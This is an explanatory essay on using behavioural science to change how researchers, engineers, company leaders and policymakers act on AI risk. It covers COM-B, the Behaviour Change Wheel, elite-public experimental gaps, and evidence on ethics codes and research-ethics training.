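# Changing the behaviour of researchers and policymakers to reduce risks from AI and other emerging technologies

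## Whose behaviour matters for AI governance and how a change in it is measured

AI governance is the collection of laws, company policies, professional norms and working habits that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it depends on what individuals do. A law against releasing untested models has little force if officials never carry out inspections, and a company's safety policy does little if an engineer sees a test fail and keeps quiet about it.

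An intervention is a deliberate attempt, such as a rule, course, payment or briefing, to change what a defined group of people does. The target behaviour is the specific, observable action that the intervention is meant to increase or reduce. Researchers have studied interventions for decades in medicine and public administration, but they have tested very few on AI risk itself. Most of the useful evidence therefore comes from the related fields of research ethics, biosecurity (preventing accidents and attacks involving dangerous organisms) and evidence-based policy (getting governments to use research findings). How far this evidence applies to AI is a matter of judgement in nearly every case.

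### Five groups and what they might do

The people whose conduct matters most fall roughly into five groups.

| Group | Example of a target behaviour | What an observer could count |
|---|---|---|
| Academic researchers | Asking for an outside review before publishing a method that others could misuse | Reviews requested before publication |
| Company researchers and engineers | Reporting a dangerous test result to someone with the power to act on it | Reports filed |
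| Company leaders | Holding back a product until outside testers have finished | Releases delayed, and for how long |
| Legislators and their staff | Sponsoring a bill on AI safety or, for staff, putting one in front of the member | Sponsorships, meetings, votes |
| Officials | Using a legal power to demand a company's test results | Demands issued |

To be useful, a target behaviour has to be narrow enough for observers to agree on whether it happened. "Taking AI risk seriously" is too broad, because two people could watch the same person for a year and disagree about whether they had done it.

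The groups differ enormously in size. Tens of thousands of academics publish on machine learning, while probably only a small number of people at a leading company can stop a release. The groups also depend on one another, because an engineer's report achieves nothing unless a leader or an official acts on it.

### From an intervention to lower risk

An intervention lowers risk only if it influences someone, that person then acts differently, and the action makes some harm less likely or less severe.

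A course that teaches engineers to report dangerous test results can fail to reduce risk at three points. Engineers may click through the slides with the sound off and learn nothing. An engineer who is convinced may still not report, because they don't know whom to tell or expect to lose their job over it. (COM-B, a model in which a behaviour requires capability, opportunity and motivation, is one way of sorting such obstacles.) Even if the engineer files a report, the risk will hardly fall if a manager overrules it or a rival releases a system with the same flaw a month later.

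A simple formula puts the links together:

benefit = N × Δp × r

N is the number of people the intervention reaches. Δp is the share of them who perform the target behaviour minus the share who would have done so anyway. r is how much one such action reduces risk.

Suppose a lecture tour reaches 1,000 AI researchers. The share who call the misuse of their work a serious problem rises from 40% to 70%, but the share who ask for an outside review before publishing rises only from 5% to 6%. Δp, the change in behaviour, is therefore 0.01, and the tour yields ten extra reviews. If one review in fifty stops a harmful release, r is 0.02, and the benefit is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.2 harmful releases prevented. Using the change in attitude (0.30) as Δp would give 6, which is thirty times too many.

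Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone meets privately with 20 executives who sign off releases, and the share who wait for outside testers rises from 30% to 50%. That makes four extra delays. If each delay has a one-in-four chance of preventing a harmful release, the expected benefit is one harmful release prevented. This is five times the benefit of the lecture tour, which had an audience 50 times as large.

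The formula is crude. It counts every action equally, which is wrong for votes, since a bill whose support rises from 30% to 45% still fails. It also leaves out how long the new behaviour lasts. The term r can be negative, for instance if a careful company's delay lets a careless one take the market. It is also by far the hardest term to estimate, because the worst harms at issue have not happened and nobody can count how many of them an action prevents. Evaluators can at least try to measure Δp, though many settle for weaker measures.

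### What evaluators measure

Evaluations differ in how far along the chain they look. With the reporting of dangerous test results as the example, the usual measures run from weakest to strongest like this:

1. Attitudes: the engineer agrees that reporting matters.
2. Intentions: the engineer expects to report the next dangerous result.
3. Self-reported behaviour: in a later questionnaire, the engineer claims to have reported one.
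4. Observed behaviour: the report is there in the company's log.
5. Lasting behaviour: engineers are still filing reports two years on, when the course is a dim memory.
6. Outcomes: fewer dangerous systems reach users.

Every measure down to self-report relies on what people say about themselves, and people who have just taken a course on reporting know which answer the organisers want. Even sincere answers can be a poor guide to conduct. Political scientists have run many experiments on framing, in which they present the same issue in different terms and see whether opinions shift. A meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) covered 138 of these experiments. According to the summary *Framing Matters More Than We Think*, framing had medium-sized effects on citizens' attitudes and emotions but a negligible effect on their political behaviour. The subjects were ordinary citizens,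 not researchers or legislators.

Researchers can observe behaviour with simple methods. In one common design, they write to public officials as constituents, randomly vary a detail of the message, and log who answers. *How Responsive are Political Elites?* (Costa, 2017) pooled the experiments on how officials respond to constituents' messages. A reply is real behaviour, but it takes little effort, and an office can answer politely and do nothing further.

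Outcomes would be the best measure, but they mostly cannot be measured because catastrophes are so rare. For AI governance, the best realistic measure is behaviour observed over a long period, but anyone using it still needs a separate argument that the behaviour reduces risk.

### What each study design can show

A good measure records what people did. To tell whether the intervention caused it, evaluators need to compare it with what those people would have done without the intervention. They can't observe this, so they use different study designs to estimate it.

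The weakest common design is the before-and-after survey, in which the same people answer questions before and after an intervention, usually without a comparison group. It can show that something changed, but not whether the cause was the intervention, the news, the passage of time, or the respondents' wish to please.

Any comparison over time has the same problem. *So You Want to Survey a State Legislator?* (Morgan, Roman and colleagues, 2023) describes a five-minute questionnaire that asked New Jersey's 120 legislators about their gender, race and ethnicity. The legislature had itself ordered the survey, with 109 members voting in favour. Two rounds of email produced 29 answers, a response rate of 24%. The researchers then phoned the chiefs of staff and aides of the members who had not replied and collected 37 more, which raised the rate to 55%. They estimate that the personal approach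 more than doubled the response rate. It may have, but a third email would probably have brought in some of those 37 answers too, since the second had brought in 13, nearly as many as the first. The estimate attributes all 37 to the phone calls.

A randomised trial would have shown whether phoning had an effect. A coin toss for each of the 91 missing members would have decided whether their office got a phone call or a third email, with the email group as the control. Because chance alone assigns members to groups, the two groups should be alike on average in party, age, workload and everything else, including things nobody recorded. If their outcomes then differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, the phone call caused the difference.

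A field experiment is a randomised trial conducted during people's ordinary work, often without their knowledge. The studies of officials' replies are examples. In a survey experiment, the researcher randomly varies the wording of a questionnaire and records the answers. This gives strong evidence about what caused differences in the answers, but rather weak evidence about how people act outside the survey.

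Sometimes researchers cannot choose who receives an intervention and have to look for a natural experiment, in which events outside their control determine who receives it. In the British House of Commons, a ballot decides which backbenchers get priority for their own bills, so one could compare winners with losers almost as in a randomised trial. Most natural experiments are less like a trial. If one US state passes a law protecting whistleblowers and its neighbour does not, comparing the two assumes that they would otherwise have changed in the same way, and a critic can always dispute that.

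### Why legislators and executives are hard to study

Political scientists use "elites" for legislators, senior officials, military officers and others with unusual power over decisions. Elites are few and busy, and many refuse on principle to take part in studies. *Congressional Staff*, an appeal for respondents on LegBranch, a website about the US Congress, acknowledges that many congressional offices have standing policies against taking surveys. Walgrave and Joly (2018) point out that scholars of politicians have no equivalent of the polling firms that sell researchers access to thousands of ordinary citizens. They add that response rates among business leaders are also exceedingly low, which suggests that trials on the heads of AI companies would be hard to run.

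A researcher who tries to survey a legislator may get an aide's answers without realising it. The New Jersey team learned from their calls that legislators seldom opened their official email and that aides decided what got through. An advocate's briefing may therefore never get past an aide. Because aides control so much, they can be a sensible target, as long as the evaluator knows that they were the ones who responded.

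Small samples also make changes in behaviour hard to detect. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) studied how people react to nuclear threats, including threats that hand the launch decision to an AI system. Its first experiment recruited 800 members of the British public and showed each half a different version of the threat. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, the difference between two groups of 400 has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. The later sample of legislators was 117 members of the UK Parliament, and splitting it in half would have raised the margin to about 18 points, much larger than the effect of most briefings or messages.

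The researchers therefore changed the design so that each member of Parliament saw both versions, in random order, and served as their own comparison. This recovers a lot of precision, at some risk that respondents guess what the researchers are testing. The polling company also limited the number of questions, so the researchers had to drop several outcomes. The study faced these limits even though its elite sample was good by the standards of the field.

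### Whether elites respond as the public does

If elites reacted to information and arguments much as everyone else does, researchers could test interventions on the public and save their limited access to legislators for the promising ones. *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Joshua Kertzer, 2022) compared 162 pairs of treatment effects from 26 studies in which the same experiment was run on elites and on ordinary people. The two groups' responses differed significantly in 39 pairs, and in only 19 (about 12%) after a correction for multiple tests. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, over 98% of the effects did not differ in sign between the two groups.

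In *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, Guntermann and Lenz (2022) reanalysed Kertzer's data. They dropped 23 effects that were placebos, were unrelated to politics or only checked that respondents had noticed the treatment, and they merged near-duplicates. The share of significant differences between elites and the public rose to 23%, but they judged that Kertzer's main finding still held. Including only elites whom researchers had met in person, so that no aide could have answered for them, barely changed the share (19%).

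Guntermann and Lenz also found that most of the treatments had no detectable effect on either group. Only 28 significantly affected the public and only 30 significantly affected elites, so similar responses may only mean that both groups ignored the message. Elites and the public responded differently to 43% of the treatments that affected the public and 63% of those that affected elites. These percentages are probably somewhat inflated, because selecting cases where one group's measured effect was large also selects cases where chance exaggerated it. Guntermann and Lenz warn that the numbers are too small for strong conclusions.

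The similarity is still a reasonable starting assumption, and some later work supports it. Curtis Bram ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public and found all of them about equally willing to entrench their own party's power. But Kertzer's elites were people such as politicians, civil servants and soldiers, so applying the result to AI engineers or company executives requires a further assumption. The result also does not show that a legislator who gives the same answer as a voter will act on it.

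Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception. Smetana and Onderco (2022), in *Elite-public gaps in attitudes to nuclear weapons*, found sizeable gaps between German parliamentarians and citizens, and Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024), in *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*, found sizeable gaps in Britain too. These are mainly gaps in the two groups' initial attitudes, not in how they respond to a treatment. Schwartz and Horowitz did find a gap in responses. Members of the public thought an automated nuclear threat more likely to end in accidental use than one under human control, while the 117 members of Parliament showed no significant difference, though a sample that small can easily miss a modest effect.

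Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, attributes the gaps to the public seldom thinking about nuclear weapons and knowing little about them. If that is right, similar gaps should appear wherever specialists have spent years on a question that most people have never considered. Some technical questions about AI risk seem to be of this kind, and on those questions the public's response to a message may be a poor predictor of an expert official's response.

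## How behavioural theory is used to choose an intervention

Behavioural theory helps organisers choose an intervention more carefully, by first working out why the people concerned are not already doing what the organiser wants. Without it, organisers tend to use the methods they already have. For example, a university puts on a course, a regulator threatens a fine, and an advocacy group writes a briefing.

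The best-known framework for choosing an intervention is COM-B, a model in which a behaviour requires capability, opportunity and motivation. Michie, van Stralen and West proposed it in *The behaviour change wheel* (2011) after reviewing 19 existing frameworks and finding that none covered every kind of intervention. They drew the three conditions from a 1991 meeting of American behavioural theorists and from an old criminal-law principle that a prosecutor must show means, opportunity and motive.

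### The parts of COM-B

Capability is a person's physical and psychological capacity to carry out a behaviour, including the necessary knowledge and skill. For example, an engineer has to recognise that a test result is dangerous before they can report it. Physical capability matters for behaviours such as exercise but seldom for office work.

Opportunity is everything outside the person that makes the behaviour possible or prompts it. It can be physical, such as time, money or an address to send the report to, or social, such as having colleagues who discuss failed tests over lunch.

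Motivation covers all the brain processes that energise and direct behaviour. Michie and colleagues divide it into reflective motivation (such as judging that a report is worth the trouble or planning to write it on Monday) and automatic motivation (such as habit, impulse or dread of talking to the manager).

West and Michie (2020), in *A Brief Introduction to the COM-B Model of Behaviour*, compare capability and opportunity to logic gates. Both have to be open, and the person must also be more motivated to do this than anything else they could do at that moment. In symbols, a person does b when

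C(b) = 1, O(b) = 1, and M(b) > M(a) for every available alternative a

where C and O are 1 if the gate is open and 0 if it is shut, and M is the strength of motivation. The last condition is easy to overlook. An engineer may sincerely want to report the result and want even more to finish the release by Friday, in which case dropping the bonus for a Friday release could do as much as a lecture on safety.

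Across a whole workforce, each condition is met by some share of people. Suppose that 80% of a company's engineers can recognise a dangerous result, 30% of those have somewhere safe to send a report, and half of those would rather report than keep quiet. Then 12% of the engineers would report. Teaching every engineer to recognise danger would raise this only to 15%, while giving 90% of them a safe channel would raise it to 36%. Real shares would not multiply so neatly, because the conditions affect one another. For example, an engineer who sees that the channel works may become more willing to use it.

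### The Behaviour Change Wheel

The Behaviour Change Wheel puts COM-B at the hub and surrounds it with nine "intervention functions", or ways an intervention can act on people. An outer ring holds seven kinds of policy an authority can use to deliver them: communication campaigns, guidelines, taxes, regulation, legislation, environmental planning and service provision. One activity can serve several functions. For example, a doctor's brief advice to drink less may educate, persuade and enable.

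The definitions below and the matching to COM-B follow Michie and colleagues. In every example, the target behaviour is an AI researcher asking for an outside review before publishing a method that others could misuse.

| Function | Definition | Parts of COM-B it can change | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Increasing knowledge or understanding | Psychological capability, reflective motivation | A seminar on how people have misused published methods |
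| Persuasion | Using communication to stir feelings or prompt action | Both kinds of motivation | A talk by a colleague who regrets a release |
| Incentivisation | Creating an expectation of reward | Both kinds of motivation | A conference prize open only to reviewed papers |
| Coercion | Creating an expectation of punishment or cost | Both kinds of motivation | A funder's threat to withhold the next grant |
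| Training | Imparting skills | Both kinds of capability | Practice at describing a method's risks to a reviewer |
| Restriction | Using rules to reduce the opportunity for a behaviour or its competitors | Both kinds of opportunity | A laboratory rule against posting code before the review |
| Environmental restructuring | Changing the physical or social context | Both kinds of opportunity, automatic motivation | A prompt about review on the submission form |
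| Modelling | Giving people an example to aspire to or imitate | Automatic motivation | A famous laboratory publishing its own reviews |
| Enablement | Increasing means or removing barriers, beyond what education, training and a changed setting do | Both kinds of capability and opportunity, automatic motivation | A paid panel of reviewers who answer within a week |

If people lack the opportunity to change their behaviour, only restriction, environmental restructuring and enablement address that lack. For example, a seminar does not help a researcher who has nobody to send a paper to.

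Michie and colleagues illustrate the diagnosis with family doctors who seldom advise smokers to quit. A study had found that one factor, worry about harming the relationship with the patient, was correlated with how often doctors gave the advice. A designer who relied on that correlation would try to reduce the worry. An analysis using COM-B begins with what the behaviour requires, so it also includes the doctors' lack of time, reminders and emotional reward. If every doctor is short of time, a survey of differences between doctors won't identify lack of time as a cause.

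*Development of a context-sensitive physical activity intervention for persons living with HIV* lists the full Behaviour Change Wheel procedure in eight steps, from defining the problem as a behaviour to choosing how to deliver the intervention. Designers choose among the options using six criteria, known as APEASE: affordability, practicability, effectiveness, acceptability, side effects and safety, and equity. The wheel gives no estimate of effectiveness, so designers have to look for one elsewhere.

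### Intentions, norms and confidence

Older theories are narrower than COM-B but make more precise predictions. Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour treats intention as the immediate cause of action. Intention depends on whether people expect the behaviour to have good consequences, whether they think others would approve, and whether they believe they can do it. *Theories for interventions to reduce physical and verbal abuse*, a review of research in health and social care, finds some overlap between these beliefs and the three parts of COM-B.

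The theory predicts that attitudes to a specific action matter more than attitudes to the general subject. Convincing researchers that AI is dangerous should therefore change their behaviour less than convincing them that an outside review is worth a week's delay. Michie and colleagues object that the theory leaves out habit, impulse and emotion.

Theories of social norms distinguish what people believe others do (descriptive norms) from what they believe others approve of (injunctive norms). They predict that people are more likely to adopt a behaviour if they hear that it is common. They also imply that a campaign criticising how few laboratories seek outside review could backfire by giving researchers the impression that skipping it is normal.

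Self-efficacy, a concept from the psychologist Albert Bandura, is people's belief in their own ability to do something. *DASP* (Larios-Vargas, Elazhary and colleagues, 2022) lists its four sources: succeeding at the task, watching similar people succeed, encouragement, and a positive emotional state. The theory predicts that a capable engineer who lacks confidence will hesitate to act, and that a small success will help more than a warning. A related concept, response efficacy, is the belief that the action will work. For example, an engineer who expects managers to ignore every report has little reason to write one.

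Much evidence exists on which of these levers change behaviour, but nearly all of it comes from outside AI. *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) brings together meta-analyses from many fields, and *Scientific Impact on Socially Beneficial Behaviors* (Albarracin, 2025) ranks the results. Interventions that improved access, social support or habits changed behaviour most, and those that targeted knowledge, beliefs, general attitudes or general skills changed it least. Targeting attitudes to the specific behaviour worked better than targeting general attitudes, as the theory of planned behaviour predicts. Interventions targeting norms had small effects, according to a summary from Albarracín's institution, the Annenberg School for Communication.

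The interventions had an average odds ratio of 1.70, weighted by how often researchers test each kind. An effect of that size would raise the share of people who do something from 20% to about 30%. Publication bias probably inflates the figure, and most of the studies were about behaviours such as diet, exercise and energy use. The studies still give some reason to doubt that more information about AI risk will, by itself, change what researchers do.

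### A worked example: records that outsiders can audit

Alexander Saeri, a behavioural scientist, has applied the method to a proposal that companies document how they develop AI systems so that outside auditors can check the work. The documents might record who a product could harm, or where the training data came from and who gave permission to use it. Saeri imagines a respected non-profit with little money that wants more companies to keep such records.

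The first step is to decide who must do what differently. Saeri proposes that machine-learning teams in mid-size AI firms document their development process. Choosing mid-size firms ensures that there are at least tens or hundreds of them, which the method needs because it looks for influences shared across a whole population. The method is less suited to the few companies at the frontier, which is a drawback because much of the most serious risk may lie there.

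The next step would be to interview and observe the teams, which Saeri did not do. The proposal uses imagined barriers to show how the method works, so they are not evidence of what real firms would say.

One barrier is that the teams have never kept an audit trail, although they know that other industries do. This inexperience is a gap in psychological capability, which education and training are suited to address. The non-profit could easily run a session in which each team documents a model it has just finished.

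Customer privacy is a harder barrier to address. Most of the teams work with customers' data and fear that detailed records would expose it to auditors, in breach of privacy rules. In COM-B, this is a lack of opportunity. Persuasion would not help, because even developers who believe in audits must obey the law. Fining firms for poor records would leave them unable to meet both obligations. Enablement is more promising. For example, a template could record the data's source and permissions without including the data itself. If the firms' lawyers concluded that the fear was mistaken, the barrier would be a lack of knowledge, and case studies of firms that had kept records within the privacy rules might be enough. The interviewers would have to find out which of the two barriers the teams face.

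Chaotic release cycles also leave the teams struggling to maintain even their internal documents. Training won't help people who know how to write a record but have no time to do it. Dedicated staff would help, but the non-profit can't pay for them. New software might make recording quicker, though Saeri warns that it could fail in firms with no good documentation practices to build on. Restriction looks stronger. A firm's leaders could block a project until they had signed off its records. But only the leaders can impose such a rule, so the non-profit would need a second target behaviour for them.

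Some teams also think that small firms already face too much regulation for the risk they pose. Their reflective motivation is weak, so the options on the wheel are education, persuasion, incentives or coercion. The non-profit has no power to fine anyone, and a fine would also reinforce the teams' complaint about regulation. Persuasion could appeal to the wish to be seen as responsible, since other teams in the example like the idea of proving they are responsible developers, which would help them attract and keep staff. A prize for the best records would be easy to run on a large scale, but it might not influence firms that don't win.

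The non-profit could sensibly start by combining the template, the training session and a public endorsement from a leading firm, while lobbying company leaders for the sign-off rule. Saeri recommends running a pilot first. With a hundred firms, the non-profit could offer the package to a random half and count how many in each half had records that an auditor could use. The records would reduce risk only if an auditor read them and someone acted on the findings.

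### Two actual uses of the method

The closest real counterpart to Saeri's imaginary interviews is a study by Larios-Vargas and colleagues, who asked why programmers still write insecure software when free guidelines and tools are plentiful. They interviewed 28 practitioners, 19 of them engineers and 9 security specialists, and used COM-B to diagnose the problem. Physical capability made little sense for programming, so they replaced it with technical and non-technical skills. They identified 33 "drivers" of secure practice in seven categories. For example, developers need tools that fit into their existing workflow, and they become frustrated when managers won't support them in prioritising security over other tasks.

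AI engineers do similar work under similar deadlines, so many of these findings probably carry over. But the researchers recruited the study's engineers through their own contacts and identified the drivers from what people said about their work. The study did not test an intervention or measure behaviour change.

The UK government has used the method on AI, though mainly to help officials adopt it. The Department for Transport's *A behavioural science and systems thinking approach* (2025) maps 48 behaviours that staff should perform once the department is using AI well, from cataloguing data to reporting problems with AI tools. Two researchers drafted the map, consulted staff in six online workshops, and used COM-B to sort some of the obstacles. They did not have time to explore the obstacles to most of the behaviours.

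The department also describes an intervention aimed at one official whose job was to buy AI training for colleagues. The official knew too little about AI to compare courses, had little time, and had few established providers to choose from. Motivation was less of a problem, although the official was overextended and may have felt apprehensive. The department chose enablement, supplying consultants, money, a faster approval route and regular check-ins with colleagues who worked on AI. The case illustrates diagnosis well, because a lecture on the importance of training would not have helped someone who already accepted it. The department does not say whether the official bought the training any sooner, and it measured no change in behaviour among other staff.

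The evidence that a wheel-based intervention can change professional conduct comes from medicine. *General practice chlamydia testing* cites a randomised trial in which an educational intervention designed with the wheel increased screening for alcohol problems, compared with practices on a waiting list. This shows that the intervention worked better than no intervention, but to show that the wheel helped, a trial would have to compare a wheel-based intervention with one that competent people had designed without the wheel.

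### Whether the frameworks predict anything

Critics complain that COM-B classifies explanations of behaviour without predicting what anyone will do. In *The COM-B System of Behaviour Change*, Marks (2020) imagines a man who is physically able to rob a bank, has found a way in and badly needs the money. He has capability, opportunity and motivation, but he doesn't rob the bank because he thinks robbery is wrong. Marks concludes that the model leaves out whether a person wants to act.

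The example depends on treating motivation as need. West and Michie count wants as well as needs as motivation, and they require the motivation for an act to be stronger than any competing one, so on their account the man was more motivated to stay at home. This answers Marks, but if the strongest motive is always the one that led to action, no single act could be evidence against the model.

Testing the COM-B model requires measuring capability, opportunity and motivation before the behaviour occurs. Keyworth, Epton and colleagues pointed out that no standard measure existed and developed a six-item questionnaire. Other researchers have assembled longer questionnaires. Willmott, Pang and Rundle-Thiele (2021), in *Capability, opportunity, and motivation*, surveyed young Australian adults and found that COM-B accounted for 31% of the variation in physical activity and 23% in eating. They ran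 a separate survey for each behaviour and relied on self-reports. Because they measured each behaviour at the same time as its supposed causes, the results cannot show what caused what.

Howlett, Schulz and colleagues used better timing in *A prospective study exploring the construct and predictive validity*, questioning 186 healthy adults and measuring their exercise a week later. They predicted 50% of the variation in exercise. But the main indicators included habit and seeing oneself as someone who exercises, so the result may partly reflect the tendency of people who already exercise to continue.

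COM-B's developers have accepted some of these criticisms. *A preview of COM-B 2.0* (West, Flanagan and Michie, 2025) breaks each part of the model into measurable variables and separates the model of an individual from that of a population, in which statistical estimates would link the parts. This would be an improvement because the model's predictions could then be tested and found wrong. For now, COM-B is best used as a checklist to avoid overlooking obstacles. Designers can't use it to predict the size of an effect or to choose who should deliver the message. The messenger can matter as much as the content. *Multidimensional targeting for tailoring* (Albarracin and Glasman, 2016) compared influences on the success of HIV-prevention programmes and found that the expertise of the person delivering the programme explained more than most of the techniques did.

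### When competition drives the conduct

A deeper objection is that these methods lead people to focus on individuals' choices rather than on changing the rules. Chater and Loewenstein (2023), in *The i-frame and the s-frame*, distinguish policies that try to improve individuals' choices within existing rules (the i-frame) from policies that change the rules (the s-frame). Both spent much of their careers on individual-level interventions and now think this emphasis was a mistake.

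One of their arguments is that nudges have small effects. They cite DellaVigna and Linos, who analysed 126 randomised trials by two large American "nudge units", government teams that test small changes to how choices are presented. The average effect was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for nudges in academic journals, and selective publication explained about 70% of the difference.

They also argue that small fixes draw support away from larger ones. In experiments by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, people who learned of a possible nudge towards green energy became less willing to support a carbon tax. Support for the tax rose again when the researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve. Companies that oppose regulation benefit from this effect. For example, an AI industry that kept voluntary audit records could point to them as a reason not to pass a law.

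The objection is strongest where firms compete. Suppose that five companies would each delay a risky release if the other four did. A COM-B analysis of any one chief executive would correctly identify weak motivation, but persuading that executive alone would lose the company's market to a rival. The remedy is a rule that binds all five. Saeri seems to recognise this difficulty. Saeri's poster on behavioural science and AI lists the corporate and state "race to the bottom" under the question of who wins and loses, separately from the question of who needs to do what differently.

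Defenders of the wheel can fairly reply that it already includes rules. Albarracin and Glasman point to its categories for legislation, taxation and environmental planning. Michie and colleagues give individual and external causes equal status, and they criticised the British government at the time for relying on nudges and neglecting coercion. But a user who begins with a chief executive's state of mind may never reach the wheel's outer ring, which contains those policy categories. In the five-company example, the useful target is the legislators who could pass the rule, and COM-B can then help explain why they haven't.

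Changing the rules may not work either, as Chater and Loewenstein concede. Albarracín told Neuroscience News, in *Predicting Human Behavior and How We Can Change It*, that administrative and legal sanctions were among the targets with "negligible effects". That finding averages over many kinds of behaviour, and a company with a compliance department may respond to a fine differently from a person deciding whether to get vaccinated. Neither side's evidence shows how AI companies would behave under a binding rule.

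### Steering people without argument

Some interventions, including most education, work by giving people reasons to change their behaviour. Others work whether or not people have such reasons. Modelling can work this way because, as West and Michie note, people imitate others without being aware of it. Critics regard such influence as manipulative because it bypasses people's judgement. Chater and Loewenstein raise a similar worry, that changing a default people don't notice may amount to a "mandate by subterfuge".

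An intervention can influence people without giving them reasons and still not be manipulative. For example, researchers can see a prompt on a submission form and can ignore it. Fines and bans are coercive, but they are usually open. A reasonable test for manipulation is whether the intervention would still work if its designers explained it to the people it affects. The APEASE criteria include acceptability, but people can't object to an influence they haven't noticed.

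The objection is more serious for legislators and officials than for most audiences of health campaigns, because the public relies on them to judge whether a danger is real. A frightening film that persuades them to vote for a measure without improving their judgement would have persuaded them just as easily if the danger were imaginary.

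## Codes of ethics, pledges and ethics training for researchers

Telling researchers how they ought to act is the cheapest way to try to change their behaviour. Professional bodies publish codes of ethics, universities run courses on them, and campaigners collect signatures on pledges.

A code or a course can teach researchers, for instance, that a common way of collecting users' data breaks a recognised standard. It can also make a norm visible. An engineer who objects to a project can point to a document that the whole profession has adopted, and the manager knows that other engineers have seen it too. A pledge adds a personal commitment. People like to think of themselves as consistent, so they should find it uncomfortable to break a promise they have signed, especially if their colleagues know about it.

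In COM-B terms, all of this targets psychological capability and reflective motivation and does little for opportunity.

### An experiment on the ACM code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, adopted a code of ethics for software work in 1972 and describes it as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code influences such decisions. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience.

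Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. All participants then read 11 vignettes (short descriptions of a dilemma) and for each chose one of two actions or answered "unsure". Most vignettes came from questions that programmers posted on an online forum.

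The code made no statistically significant difference on any vignette, among students or professionals. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran software that cut pollution only during official tests. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code would have written such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. The margin of error on the difference between the groups can reach about 19 percentage points for the professionals and 25 for the students. On the vignette about a responsibility to report, 71% of professionals who had seen the code chose the first of the two actions, compared with 59% of those who had not, and the gap among students was about as wide. This vignette was picked out of eleven, so the gap could easily be due to chance. But a code that changed the decisions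 of one developer in eight would be well worth having, and this experiment would probably not have detected an effect of that size.

The control group had also just read that their employer cared about ethics, so the result suggests that the code adds little to a sentence about ethics. It doesn't show what happens in a company that never mentions the subject. Some vignettes also left little room for improvement. For example, only one of the 63 students would have taken company data home on a personal drive.

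Vignettes measure intentions, so they would miss any slow effect a real code may have through colleagues who cite it in arguments. But these participants had the code in front of them, with no deadline and no boss, and it is hard to think of a setting where a code could more easily influence an answer. Among earlier vignette studies in other fields, McNamara and colleagues list six that found fewer unethical decisions when a code was present and two that found no effect.

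They also tested whether knowing about a real scandal affected the answers. After the questionnaire, 19 of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them had been willing to write the cheating software. Of the other 44, 12 had been willing (p = 0.013). In a short review of the experiment, *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?*, Anandayuvaraj (2022) remarks that the technology industry will supply plenty of such stories to teach from. The finding is only suggestive, because students were not randomly assigned to know about the scandal. Those who follow engineering scandals may be more careful people anyway, and they may also have recognised the vignette and known which answer looked bad. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the result can't be checked against the professionals' answers. A lecturer could easily test the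 idea by telling the story to a random half of a class.

One explanation for weak computing codes is that nothing happens to people who ignore them. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) compares software with medicine, where a doctor who behaves unethically can lose the licence to practise. Programmers don't need a licence, and the ACM can't stop anyone from programming. If this explanation is right, much of the effect of medical codes comes from the penalty, and copying their text without it won't achieve much.

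### What ethics courses teach

Courses have much more evidence behind them than codes do. Researchers usually report a course's effect as a standardised difference:

d = (average score with training − average score without it) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary from person to person. If d is 0.5, the average trained person scores higher than about 69% of untrained people. Many evaluations only compare scores before and after the course, which tends to inflate the measured effect.

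Antes, Murphy and colleagues (2009), in *A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences*, pooled 26 evaluations and called the overall effect modest. Watts and colleagues pooled 66 studies in 2017 and got an average of 0.78 for knowledge, but only 0.39 for moral reasoning and 0.25 for moral judgement. A narrower set of 30 studies, all of courses on research integrity and published between 1990 and early 2020, gives these averages:

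| Outcome | What the tests measured | Average effect (d) | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Understanding and recall of rules and concepts | 0.64 | 28 |
| Judgement | Reasoning through an ethical problem | 0.41 | 23 |
| Sensitivity | Noticing that a situation raises an ethical problem | 0.42 | 13 |
| Attitudes | Endorsement of the norms of good research | 0.46 | 6 |
| Behaviour | Actual or planned conduct, including moral courage and confidence | 0.69 | 5 |

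The result in the last row is the least reliable, though it looks the most encouraging. It is based on 121 people and counts their intentions and confidence as behaviour. Correcting for studies that probably went unpublished lowers the figure for judgement to 0.33.

Courses in which learners worked out how they would personally handle a problem, including the emotions and pressures involved, improved judgement by 0.63 on average. These courses often used role play. Courses that discussed cases as an intellectual exercise improved it by only 0.13, although many teachers of research ethics regard case discussion as the best method.

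Applying ethical guidelines to cases improved learners' knowledge of the guidelines but not their judgement. Across all outcomes combined, courses that taught no guidelines did better than those that did, perhaps because people resist conclusions they have not reached for themselves. Few courses left guidelines out, so this difference could be due to chance, but it fits well with the ACM result.

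The effect of course length is harder to interpret. Watts and colleagues found larger effects for courses of under eight hours (0.61) than for those of 16 hours or more (0.39), possibly because short courses teach facts, which are easier to learn and test than judgement. In the narrower set of 30 studies, however, courses of under five hours seemed to do somewhat worse than longer ones once other differences were taken into account.

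### Whether training changes conduct

*Preventing misconduct and promoting integrity in research and publication*, a 2016 Cochrane review, covered 31 controlled studies with 9,571 participants. Of these, 21 were about plagiarism, and many had students as participants. None looked at the fabrication or falsification of results. The reviewers rated the evidence very low quality and concluded that the effect of training on misconduct is uncertain.

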